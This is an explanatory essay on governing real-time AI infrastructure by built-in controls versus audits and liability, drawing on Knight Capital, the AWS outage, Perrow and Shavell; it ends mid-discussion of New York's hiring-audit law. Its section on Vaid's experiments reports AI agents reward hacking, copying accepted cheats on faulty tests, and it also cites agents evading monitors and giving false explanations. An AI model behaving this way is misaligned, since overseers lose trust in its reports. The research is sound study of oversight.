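# Governing real-time AI infrastructure by design or by audit: fail-safes, override and traceability

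## What governing by design and auditing afterwards mean

Automated systems place orders on stock exchanges, release payments, balance power grids, steer vehicles and allocate computing capacity, and AI runs a growing part of this work. Real-time AI infrastructure means AI-driven systems that act continuously on services other people depend on, often faster than a person could review their actions. Ex ante governance of these systems applies rules and controls before a system acts or causes harm. Ex post governance uses audits, investigations, penalties and lawsuits after a system has acted. Most legal regimes use both, so the disagreement is mainly over how much weight to give each. Many of the best-documented failures involved ordinary automation without AI, but the choice between the two approaches is the same for those systems.

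### A spending limit and a quarterly audit

A company that lets software choose suppliers, place orders and pay for them might require a manager to approve any order above €50,000. It can enforce this rule in the software, which checks each order before sending it and holds any above the limit until a manager approves it. Or it can let every order through and have an auditor search last quarter's payments for large ones that nobody approved. The company can then try to recover the money, discipline someone or repair the software.

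Besanson (2026) simulated almost exactly this case in *SARC*, a proposal for building regulatory obligations into AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by taking actions through other software. In each of 50 runs, an agent handled 1,000 orders with a median value of about €4,900. It was scored on the total amount it spent, a deliberately poor target that rewarded breaking the limit. About 27 orders per run went through above the limit without approval when the only control was an audit, and none did when each order was checked first.

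Both numbers follow from the simulation's assumptions. The chosen distribution puts roughly 27 in 1,000 orders above €50,000, and the zero results from assuming a check that never errs. A plain if-then rule also achieved zero. The simulation is more useful for comparing how much delay and human review each approach adds. The audit added no delay and sent nothing to a human reviewer. Besanson's full set of controls, which also covered orders from first-time suppliers, sent about 160 cases per 1,000 orders to a person and added an assumed 21 milliseconds to each step.

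A design mandate is a legal duty to build a stated property or function into a system. A law requiring the same company to build the approval check into its software would be one. A fail-safe system moves to a low-risk state when it detects a fault. In Besanson's design, if the manager is away and a request for approval goes unanswered, the system refuses the order once the time for a reply runs out. Override is a person's power to stop, correct or take over from the system, such as a finance director's power to freeze all payments. The audit trail is the time-ordered record of what the system received, decided and did, and of who intervened. Traceability is the ability to use that record to follow a bad payment back to its causes and the people responsible.

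Besanson ranks the places where a limit can be set by how hard the limit is to get around. The weakest is the prompt, the plain-language text that tells an agent what to do. A company that only tells its agent not to spend more than €50,000 has not built that limit into the system. Code in the program that coordinates the agent is firmer, although the agent may find another way to take the same action. A payment tool that refuses large orders is firmer still, and the firmest place is outside the agent, for instance in a gateway that every payment must pass through.

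### Before release, during operation and after harm

People who call for ex ante regulation sometimes mean approval before release and sometimes controls that act while a system runs. The distinction matters because the two fail in different ways.

Approval before release means that someone tests or certifies a system before allowing it to be used. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe that regulation of AI in control of physical processes tends to take this form, and they describe the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as including something close to a driving test for the vehicle. The weakness of this approach is that it assesses the system only as it was on the day of the test. Reed and colleagues draw attention to "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's conduct shifts as its interactions accumulate. A certificate issued in January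 may therefore be poor evidence of how the same agent behaves in June.

Controls that act during operation belong partly to both categories. Someone chose the €50,000 threshold and wrote the code long before any particular order, so the control is ex ante in its design, but it acts when an order is about to leave. Usage varies, and Besanson contrasts enforcement during operation with constraining an agent's behaviour ex ante. Some of these controls run after the action. Besanson's design includes a check just after each order, too late to stop that order but in time to affect the next one. In the simulation, the agent was supposed to slow down once spending over 24 hours reached €475,000. A comparison system that checked individual orders but had no response to this total overshot it about 937 times per 1,000 orders. With a check after each order and an automatic slowdown, the figure fell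 to about 99. Besanson credits the slowdown rather than anything special about the framework, which seems right. Such a check could be called an audit, but its result reaches the system before the next order, whereas an ordinary audit's result arrives the next quarter.

Review after harm still depends on a system's designers, because an auditor can examine only the records that someone chose to keep. Besanson requires the system to generate its audit trail as it runs, so that nobody has to reconstruct it later. Each entry holds the situation before and after the action, the rules that the system checked and the results, and the chain of people and programs on whose authority it acted. Given that record and the list of rules, a program can check every order mechanically, without access to the AI model. The check shows only whether the agent followed its written rules, which may themselves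 be wrong, and Besanson says explicitly that a system that can be audited in this way need not be safe or lawful.

Reed and colleagues think an investigator cannot rely on asking the agent afterwards why it acted, because a language model will give a plausible explanation that need not be true. They also describe an incentive for companies to monitor their AI lightly, since thorough monitoring produces evidence against the company and light monitoring lets it plead ignorance. If they are right, a regulator who would prefer to rely entirely on review after the fact still needs at least one design mandate, a duty to keep adequate records.

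### From code as a regulator to privacy by design

The idea that design can regulate behaviour as law does predates AI agents by decades. Its best-known version comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whose *The Laws of Cyberspace* (1998) argued that four kinds of constraint regulate behaviour: law, social norms, market prices and "architecture", meaning the world as people find it, including the parts that other people made. Online, the architecture is code. Lessig compared two university networks that ran on the same internet protocols. At the University of Chicago, anyone could plug in a machine and go online anonymously. At Harvard, only registered machines could connect, and the university could monitor and trace what each one did. Administrators chose these designs, and those at Chicago did so on free-speech grounds. Anyone investigating an incident afterwards would have had far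 more evidence at Harvard.

In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) distinguished law from architecture by when each takes effect. Law, in its simplest form, threatens punishment after an offence, whereas architecture imposes what he called a "simultaneous constraint". A brick wall, for example, stops a trespasser immediately, without a court.

A small proof in Besanson's paper shows why that difference matters for a system that maximises a score. Suppose playing safe earns nothing. A risky action earns a gain G with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it causes a forbidden outcome, for which the designers subtract a penalty M. The expected score of the risky action is (1 − ε)G − εM, which is positive whenever ε < G/(G + M). So even with a penalty 99 times as large as the gain, the system will take the risk whenever the forbidden outcome is less likely than 1 in 100. A check that blocks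 the risky action prevents it at any probability. Besanson acknowledges that the result is narrow. If the designers know the probability, a large enough finite penalty will deter the system. The proof shows only that no single finite penalty works for every probability. Blocking the action also means losing the gain whenever nothing would have gone wrong.

Lessig saw that governments could use architecture as well as compete with it. A legislature can regulate code so that the code regulates people, which is the idea behind a design mandate. One of Lessig's examples was a statute requiring browser makers to include a "kids mode" that would tell websites the user was a minor, and requiring the sites to block unsuitable material. But Lessig did not recommend the technique everywhere it would work. The 1998 essay warned about an FBI proposal to make manufacturers build a way for government agents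 to read encrypted messages. Lessig argued that American constitutional law offered little protection against such rules and that the resulting products would give repressive governments the same access. A later magazine essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000), argued that programmers will decide how code regulates, and that the public may or may not have a part in the decision. One of its examples was RealJukebox, a music program that secretly examined users' hard disks and reported back to the company.

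Privacy was also where the idea first became a set of design principles. Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, developed the concept of "privacy by design" in the 1990s. In *Privacy by Design*, Cavoukian (2009) reduced it to seven principles, the first of which is that protection comes "before-the-fact, not after". Engineers should build privacy into a system's architecture instead of adding it later, and people should be protected by default, without having to do anything. Another principle calls for independent verification that systems work as promised, so Cavoukian did not treat design as a replacement for scrutiny. The least convincing principle is that good design avoids trade-offs between privacy and other aims. Even if that holds for privacy, it does not hold for payments, where Besanson's controls stopped the forbidden orders but created a steady queue of cases for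 human reviewers.

The principle became a general legal duty in Article 25 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must adopt "appropriate technical and organisational measures" both when it decides on the means of processing and during the processing. By default, it may process only the data needed for each purpose. This limit covers how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can access them. The duty became enforceable on 25 May 2018 (European Data Protection Supervisor [EDPS], 2018). Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) add that controllers must regularly review whether their measures work and that the duty also covers existing systems.

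Article 25 therefore applies to daily operation as well as design. Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, reads it as requiring organisations to integrate core data protection principles into the development of their systems. As a design mandate, though, it is loose. It gives pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes, for instance) as an example, and otherwise requires controllers to weigh the state of the art, the cost and the risks. Whether a measure is "appropriate" is much easier to dispute than whether a €50,000 check exists, which an inspector can establish in an afternoon.

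### Extending the idea to AI agents

Several works from 2026 apply this reasoning to agents. Reed and colleagues do so most directly, starting from Cavoukian and Article 25. They argue that a company using an agent cannot meet its duties merely by having a policy for reviewing the agent's decisions. It must impose technical restrictions so that the agent cannot go beyond what the company expected. Their reason is that an agent's actions are hard to predict and equally hard to explain afterwards, and one breach is little guide to whether another will follow. They want reviewers to have access to logs while the system is running, possibly with authority to suspend it, and they expect that only automated supervisors could do this.

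*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through philosophy. It argues that closely supervising every step defeats the purpose of using an agent, while loose review afterwards misses failures that build up over a series of steps. A run of €40,000 orders, each within the limit, would be a simple example. The paper proposes that the person in charge set out in advance the considerations that govern the agent's conduct, then revise them after inspecting what it does. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, offer a more practical rule. They separate agency, what a system can do, from autonomy, how far it acts without people. As autonomy rises, people catch fewer errors, so designers should narrow what the system can do. If nobody will check the purchasing agent's orders, it should have fewer suppliers to choose from and a lower spending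 limit.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that basic architectural decisions become fixed during design, and that the opportunity to add meaningful controls to an agent can shrink substantially after deployment. This is an argument for settling such things early. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes the strictest approach, a model for large organisations in which every autonomous act must be explicitly authorised, continuously audited and reversible. Reversibility is hard to achieve for anything that moves money or electricity.

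Little of this work rests on measurements of systems in use. Goujon's book reports no empirical results, and its central guarantee, that every act the system admits carries a verified authorisation, holds only if every path an agent could take passes through a correct checkpoint. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* acknowledges that deployed agents do not seem to meet its requirements at present. Reed and colleagues warn that training an agent to reach goals may also teach it ways around its monitors and limits. This supports Besanson's recommendation to put limits outside the agent, but a limit's design is weak evidence that it works until someone has tried to break it.

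The knowledge needed to write the rules is also divided between developers, who understand a model's weaknesses, and customers, who know how they will use it. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators know, or can learn, enough about particular uses to prescribe how to manage the risks, and they suspect that the law will often have to let companies devise their own safeguards. Such a law might require every purchasing agent to have an enforced spending ceiling but let the company decide whether €50,000 is the right one.

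## How speed and interconnection limit after-the-fact review

The main argument for building controls into a system is about time. An intervention prevents harm only if someone, or some program, notices the fault, decides what to do and makes the response take effect before the damage becomes permanent. Written as a condition:

detection time + decision time + time for the intervention to work < time to harm

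Time to harm is the time between the start of a fault and irreversible damage. A quarterly audit may take three months to detect an unapproved payment by the purchasing agent. That may be soon enough if the supplier is an established company that will refund the money, but even an audit the next morning would be too late if the supplier was a fraud and has already emptied its account.

### An engineering rule applied to AI agents

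Safety engineers have used versions of this condition for years. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in cars, the time a system takes to detect a fault and reach a safe state must be less than the time between the fault and the hazardous event (*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, 2024). Industrial plants use a similar quantity called process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from the industry association EEMUA, defines it as the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. A common rule of thumb is that the safety function should respond in less than half that time, which leaves a margin for error (Dearden, *Specifying SIF Response Time*, 2022).

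These rules have no separate term for decision time, because an automatic valve follows its settings. A person who has to read an alert, work out what it means and get permission to act can add minutes or hours.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, turn the condition into a design constraint for AI. They consider a company that develops AI and uses coding agents on its own software. One hazard they list is an agent that works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. Their constraint requires oversight to be quick enough for any action that affects safety. When it is not, the system must detect the gap and either slow the agent down or hold its output until oversight catches up. If harm has already occurred, the company must halt the agent, audit everything it did during the gap and change the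 design before restarting it. The constraint is loosely worded, since it requires a delay to be shorter than a "velocity", but they presumably mean the condition above.

Carlucci and colleagues modeled the company from public documents, which put the delay between the end of an agent's session and human review at about 30 minutes. By then, automated pipelines may have passed the agent's code on to other systems. A shutdown command can also come too late because the company's approval procedure is slow or the warning sat in a queue. The researchers had no operating data from any developer, so they can identify ways delay could defeat oversight but not how often it does.

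Slowing an agent down is costly, so a company may review fewer of its actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests limiting the delay by having the controlling software trace which of the agent's planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval and let the others continue. A €60,000 order waiting for a manager's approval would then hold up the delivery booking for those goods but not an unrelated order for stationery. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises a broader doubt about intervention, warning that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that act at superhuman speed and interact with one another.

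### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented example of a missed deadline comes from automation without AI. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million through faulty order-routing software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings in a settlement order, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying them.

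According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault began years earlier. Knight's router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to determine when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on. A technician began installing the new code on 27 July but missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

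From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the incoming orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg without a working counter and kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

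Senior staff noticed the problem almost immediately, but Knight spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to do. At the opening, staff could see a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring tool had no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well and made the losses worse.

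If the losses had built up evenly, Knight would have lost about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second, and an automatic cut-off after two seconds would have limited the loss to roughly $340,000. The even rate is a simplification, because the loss depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares, and the orders probably came faster once staff had removed the good code. Still, the cut-off would have mattered unless the estimate is wrong by a factor of more than a thousand.

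Knight could readily have built such a cut-off. The SEC pointed out that the firm could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account that held the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the account to any control that would stop the orders. If the positions grew at an even rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, and the account would have passed its limit within the first second. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

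Speed only partly explains the failure. Staff had almost an hour and a half to act on the emails before the market opened, and a second technician could have checked the servers in the several days before that. Knight had also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices. Knight reviewed that loss in good time but drew too narrow a lesson from it, fixing that particular system without asking whether the firm could stop erroneous orders in general.

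The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty more than 14 months after the event, less than 3% of what Knight had lost. It was the SEC's first case under the market access rule, which already required brokers to have controls against such errors. Knight had left the limit unconnected even with hundreds of millions of dollars of its own at stake, which is a reason to doubt that the prospect of a fine would have made it more careful.

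### When one fault reaches other systems

Knight's orders also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%, so some investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have. The sociologist Charles Perrow had described this kind of connection decades earlier. His book *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999; first published in 1984) calls a system tightly coupled when its processes cannot wait and, once started, must finish within a certain time. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* adds that the order of the steps is fixed, there is little slack, and substitutes exist only where designers provided them. A dam is tightly coupled because the failure of one part brings down others. A university is loosely coupled, since someone else can teach an absent lecturer's class and a dean can postpone or withdraw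 a mistaken decision.

The other half of Perrow's theory is complexity, meaning that parts can interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily understand. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators could easily have handled any one of four failures. Together, the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Perrow argues that accidents are inevitable, even if rare, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Knight's failure does not quite fit this theory, because the SEC identified ordinary mistakes that a simple check would have caught.

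The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, fits the theory better. Users lost access to many services, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Snapchat and Venmo, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). The cause was again ordinary automation. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that maintained the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

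Several copies of the program that updated DynamoDB's list of addresses ran independently, so that one could cover for another. One unusually slow copy checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but while it worked, a second copy installed a much newer list. The slow copy then overwrote the newer list with its old one, which the second copy's clean-up routine deleted as out of date. This left DynamoDB with no address, and the automation could not repair the damage. Controls that act beforehand can also fail because of timing, as this check did when its result went out of date before the program acted on it.

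The fault began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October and immediately cut off every system that needed a new connection to the database. Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but most of the disruption came after that repair and lasted until 2:20 p.m. While the database was unreachable, the service that runs AWS's virtual servers had been losing track of its physical machines. When the database came back, the service tried to re-register so many machines that the attempts timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers reduced the incoming work, restarted parts of the service and had the machines registered again by 5:28 a.m.

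A backlog of network settings then left new servers without proper connections. Automatic health checks wrongly flagged working equipment as broken and took it out of service, until engineers switched off the automatic response at 9:36 a.m.

Tight coupling therefore shortens the time to harm, because a fault reaches other systems quickly, and it can also slow the response. The outage disabled internal tools that AWS's engineers needed for the repair, and for almost three hours customers could not open support cases online.

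AWS reviewed the outage relatively quickly, publishing its summary three days later. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* criticized the summary for not explaining why the repair took so long. By then, AWS had disabled the address software worldwide until it could fix the fault. The review came too late to shorten the outage, but it produced a design rule for future ones, a planned limit on how much capacity one load balancer (a system that spreads traffic across servers) could remove after failed health checks.

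Researchers disagree about how much to expect from such rules. Perrow warned that extra safeguards make a system more complex and may create new kinds of accident, and the AWS health checks are a fair example. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find this too pessimistic because Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, adding backup parts. They argue that engineers can often make a system safer by simplifying it or loosening the coupling between its parts. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors, restricts how aircraft pass between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. The distance between two aircraft is, in effect, time to harm built into the system. Perrow also recommended looser coupling, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to, and both accept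 that it usually reduces efficiency somewhat.

Complexity can weaken a review even when reviewers have plenty of time. Perrow's article describes a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia that safety inspectors declared very safe shortly before an accident. The inspectors returned afterwards, judged that an accident had been waiting to happen, and fined the company. An investigator who knows the outcome can always find conditions that seem to explain it. Perrow complains that nobody then examines the plants that had the same conditions but no accident.

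### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

AI agents can be linked through something as simple as a shared file. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent could cheat, for instance, by making its code return the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

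When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid planted records that differed in a single feature, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the main model in the study, and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1.

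Some of the experiments tested corrections that arrived late, and these bear most directly on review after the fact:

| What agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| An unmarked cheat, plus a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, plus the same warning | 82% |
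| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The audit helped, but about two-thirds of the agents still copied the cheat. The warning worked much better when the system had not yet accepted the cheat. The AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but the behaviour still spread. Agents could read the rejected code, which showed them how to pass the test. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

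In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later. It rose to only 12% where planted honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others did so 2% of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the planted records, because neighbours worked on the same problem and some problems may be easier to cheat on.

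These rates do not apply to every group of agents. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, all the tasks were programming problems, and the first 14 experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A company's choice of model may therefore matter as much as how it connects its agents.

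Vaid also measured the spread in rounds of work, not minutes, so the results cannot be applied directly to the timing condition. A separate study by Paglieri and colleagues gives some idea of the speed. According to tbreak, one agent's trick for passing fake proofs helped a group clear its 34 remaining problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents objected but had no way to stop it. Something similar seems to have happened in a real incident in 2026, although the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the agents who picked up the behaviour may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

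### Harms that leave time for review

Many harms from AI develop much more slowly, and for these the timing argument is much weaker. Suppose a bank's lending model approves 60% of applicants from one group and only 50% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. Checking a single application would probably not reveal the bias, since any one refusal might have an innocent explanation. The bias shows in the pattern across many decisions, and a standard statistical test needs about 390 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. If the bank receives 200 applications a month from each group, collecting enough data takes about two months, so a quarterly audit is not much slower than the fastest possible check on live decisions.

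Testing the model on past applications before release might have found the problem sooner, but it would not have found a bias that appeared only later, as the mix of applicants changed.

The audit comes in time for the bank to reopen the refused applications and pay compensation, but too late for an applicant who lost a house while waiting. Its timeliness depends on whether someone can still reverse the harm, and some fast actions are easier to reverse than slow ones. *AI Agents Under EU Law* makes the same distinction. It expects oversight to need after-the-fact review and continuous monitoring as well as real-time control, but requires the means to intervene in real time where an agent's actions are irreversible.

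Slow review is also the natural way to find out whether fast controls still work. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company's safeguards could weaken over weeks and months without any single failure. Staff grant exceptions and do not withdraw them, someone removes an alert that has never caught anything, and the amount of AI-written code grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. These changes all respond to the same pressure to get work done, and together they weaken the safeguards. A check that blocks individual actions will not detect this, because each change is reasonable by itself.

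Carlucci and colleagues therefore want companies to report figures such as the time from alert to intervention, the number and age of exceptions, and how much work agents do relative to the number of reviewers. An auditor could collect these every quarter and compare the response time with how quickly harm could occur. Knight's reviews before August 2012 mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or the fact that the monitoring tool could not stop an order.

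## When rules in advance work better than liability and audits, and when they do not

A lawsuit or audit that comes too late to prevent one accident may still prevent others, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take care beforehand. Economists of law have long asked whether that reason is strong enough. The best-known answer comes from the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, who compared liability, where an injured party sues for damages, with regulation, where a public authority sets a standard that companies must meet before they may operate. Fines after the event work much like liability, because they make carelessness expensive if someone detects it, so most of the comparison applies to them too.

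### Who knows, who can pay and who will sue

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors that decide whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to administer. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the example of someone who chops down a tree that lands on a neighbour's garage. Liability works well here because the tree's owner knows more about it than any official, everyone can see who caused the damage, and the owner can probably afford the repair. It works badly for pollution, because the damage may exceed the polluter's assets, appear decades later, or be spread so thinly across so many people that none of them finds a lawsuit worthwhile.

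AI-run infrastructure has something in common with both. The operator of a payment system or power network usually knows its own equipment, and the cost of a precaution, better than a regulator does, which favours liability. But the operator may know little about who depends on it. A cloud provider may be unable to tell whether a customer's database serves a photo app or a hospital, while a regulator that collects incident reports from a whole industry could learn this. Shavell's extended model covers this situation, in which only the company knows one part of the risk and only the regulator knows another. The more that companies underestimate the part they cannot see, the stronger the case for rules.

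The largest cloud and AI companies could pay for most accidents, but a start-up that sells purchasing agents to a hundred hospitals could not. Insurance can fill the gap, although an insured company may take less care, a problem known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which examines whether insurers could in effect regulate the developers of the most advanced AI, notes that moral hazard is typically worse when the policy covers harm to other people. This is because people insured against their own injury still want to avoid it.

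Liability looks weakest when the people harmed are unlikely to sue. An outage that costs five million people $4 each does $20 million of harm, but nobody has a reason to sue over $4. AI also makes claims harder to prove, because its workings are opaque and several companies may have contributed to one system. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a patient has a fairly clear claim against the local company, but the American developer's liability is unsettled.

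Liability is generally cheaper to administer than rules set in advance, because courts act only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator must inspect careful and careless companies alike. The savings are largest when accidents are rare. They shrink when software can check compliance cheaply, or when each lawsuit needs experts to reconstruct what an AI system did.

### A precaution that liability fails to buy

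Suppose an automatic cut-off for an AI-controlled system costs $0.6 million and reduces the chance of a $100 million accident from 2% to 1%. The cut-off reduces expected losses by $1 million, which is more than it costs, so society is better off with it. A company that always paid for its accidents in full would buy it.

In Shavell's model, the company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

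x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where p(x) is the probability of an accident, q the probability of a lawsuit, h the harm and y the company's assets. Society would prefer it to minimise x + p(x)h. A company with $40 million in assets cannot lose more than $40 million, so the cut-off saves it only $0.4 million and it does without. A company that could pay in full but faces a 50% chance of a lawsuit saves $0.5 million and also does without.

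These results assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. Buying the cut-off would then remove its liability altogether, including liability for the 1% of cases in which the accident happens anyway:

| Company | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
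|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, certain to face a lawsuit | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| $40 million in assets, certain to face a lawsuit | $0.4 million | $0.8 million |
| Can pay in full, 50% chance of a lawsuit | $0.5 million | $1.0 million |
| $40 million in assets, 50% chance of a lawsuit | $0.2 million | $0.4 million |

If the cut-off costs $0.6 million, negligence liability gives every company except the last a reason to install it. This works only if a court can tell afterwards that the cut-off was the reasonable precaution, and if the company can predict that the court will reach that conclusion. An enforced rule requiring the cut-off would give all four companies a reason to install it, whatever their assets or chance of being sued.

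### When the regulator picks the wrong precaution

The rule's own weakness is that someone has to know what to require. If a second operator could cause only $20 million of harm, the same cut-off would save $0.2 million and waste $0.4 million.

Shavell works through a case of this kind with smaller numbers. Companies could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the regulator knows the range but not how much harm each one could cause. The best single standard requires every company to spend $86.12 on care. That is too strict for the least dangerous companies, which should spend about $69, and too lax for the most dangerous, which should spend about $92.

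That regulator errs only about how much care to require, but a real one may also require the wrong kind. For example, a rule might make all 50 operators in an industry shut down whenever two sensors disagree, in a network where a sudden shutdown is itself dangerous. If the rule costs each operator $0.6 million and raises the chance of the $100 million accident from 2% to 2.5%, it costs society $1.1 million per operator, or $55 million in all. AWS made a similar mistake, without a rule requiring it, with the health checks that took working equipment out of service. AWS could switch its checks off within hours, whereas an operator bound by a bad rule must wait for the regulator to change it, even if its own engineers can see that the rule is wrong.

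### Why a modest rule and liability work better together

Shavell's main result is that combining advance rules with liability is generally best. The rule sets a minimum, and the threat of liability pushes the more dangerous companies above it. The regulator can therefore set the minimum lower than it would without liability, which spares the safest companies some unnecessary expense.

How much lower the minimum should be depends on how well liability works. If the companies in Shavell's example have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing a lawsuit, the best minimum falls from $86.12 to $70, and it affects only those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm. With $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of a lawsuit, the best minimum is $76. With $60,000 and 50%, it stays at $86.12 because liability is too weak to push any company above the minimum. If companies can always pay for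 the harm they cause and always face a lawsuit, no rule is needed.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. The companies in their model can pay damages and do face lawsuits, but they do not know how much care a court will consider sufficient. A company's expected cost at precaution level x is C(x) + A(x)R(x), where C is the cost of precaution, A the expected cost of accidents and R the probability that a court finds its precaution inadequate.

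Spending a little more on safety therefore reduces both the cost of accidents and the company's chance of losing in court. If the company can predict the court's standard fairly closely, the second benefit is large, and the company will spend too much. If the standard is very uncertain, a little more care barely changes its chances in court, and it will spend too little. A minimum rule then helps because the company knows that no court will accept less. The same rule makes things worse when companies are already overcautious.

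Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering, which was then new, as an example of a very uncertain standard. AI seems to fit at least as well. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that under proposals such as California's SB 1047, judges and juries would decide how much care a developer should have taken to stop customers from misusing its model. Few developers could predict how much care a court would require.

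In both models, the legal minimum should be below the ideal level of care wherever liability still has some force. For the purchasing agent, the law might set a higher limit on unapproved orders than most companies would choose, because the risk of paying for mistakes would push companies to set lower limits themselves. The advice changes for a system whose failure could cause damage many times greater than its operator could pay for. Kolstad and colleagues suggest relying on rules alone, set at the ideal level of care, when a successful lawsuit is impossible, as it might be for a harm so new that people only suspect it could be catastrophic.

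Both models also assume that companies obey the rule. Shavell thought imperfect enforcement would not essentially change the results, while Kolstad and colleagues expected it to complicate them. Experience in New York supports the second view.

### New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may not use such a tool unless someone has audited it for bias and they have given the required notices. The audit must be independent and annual, and the employer must publish the results. The law requires this review before a tool is used but sets no limit on how biased the tool may be.

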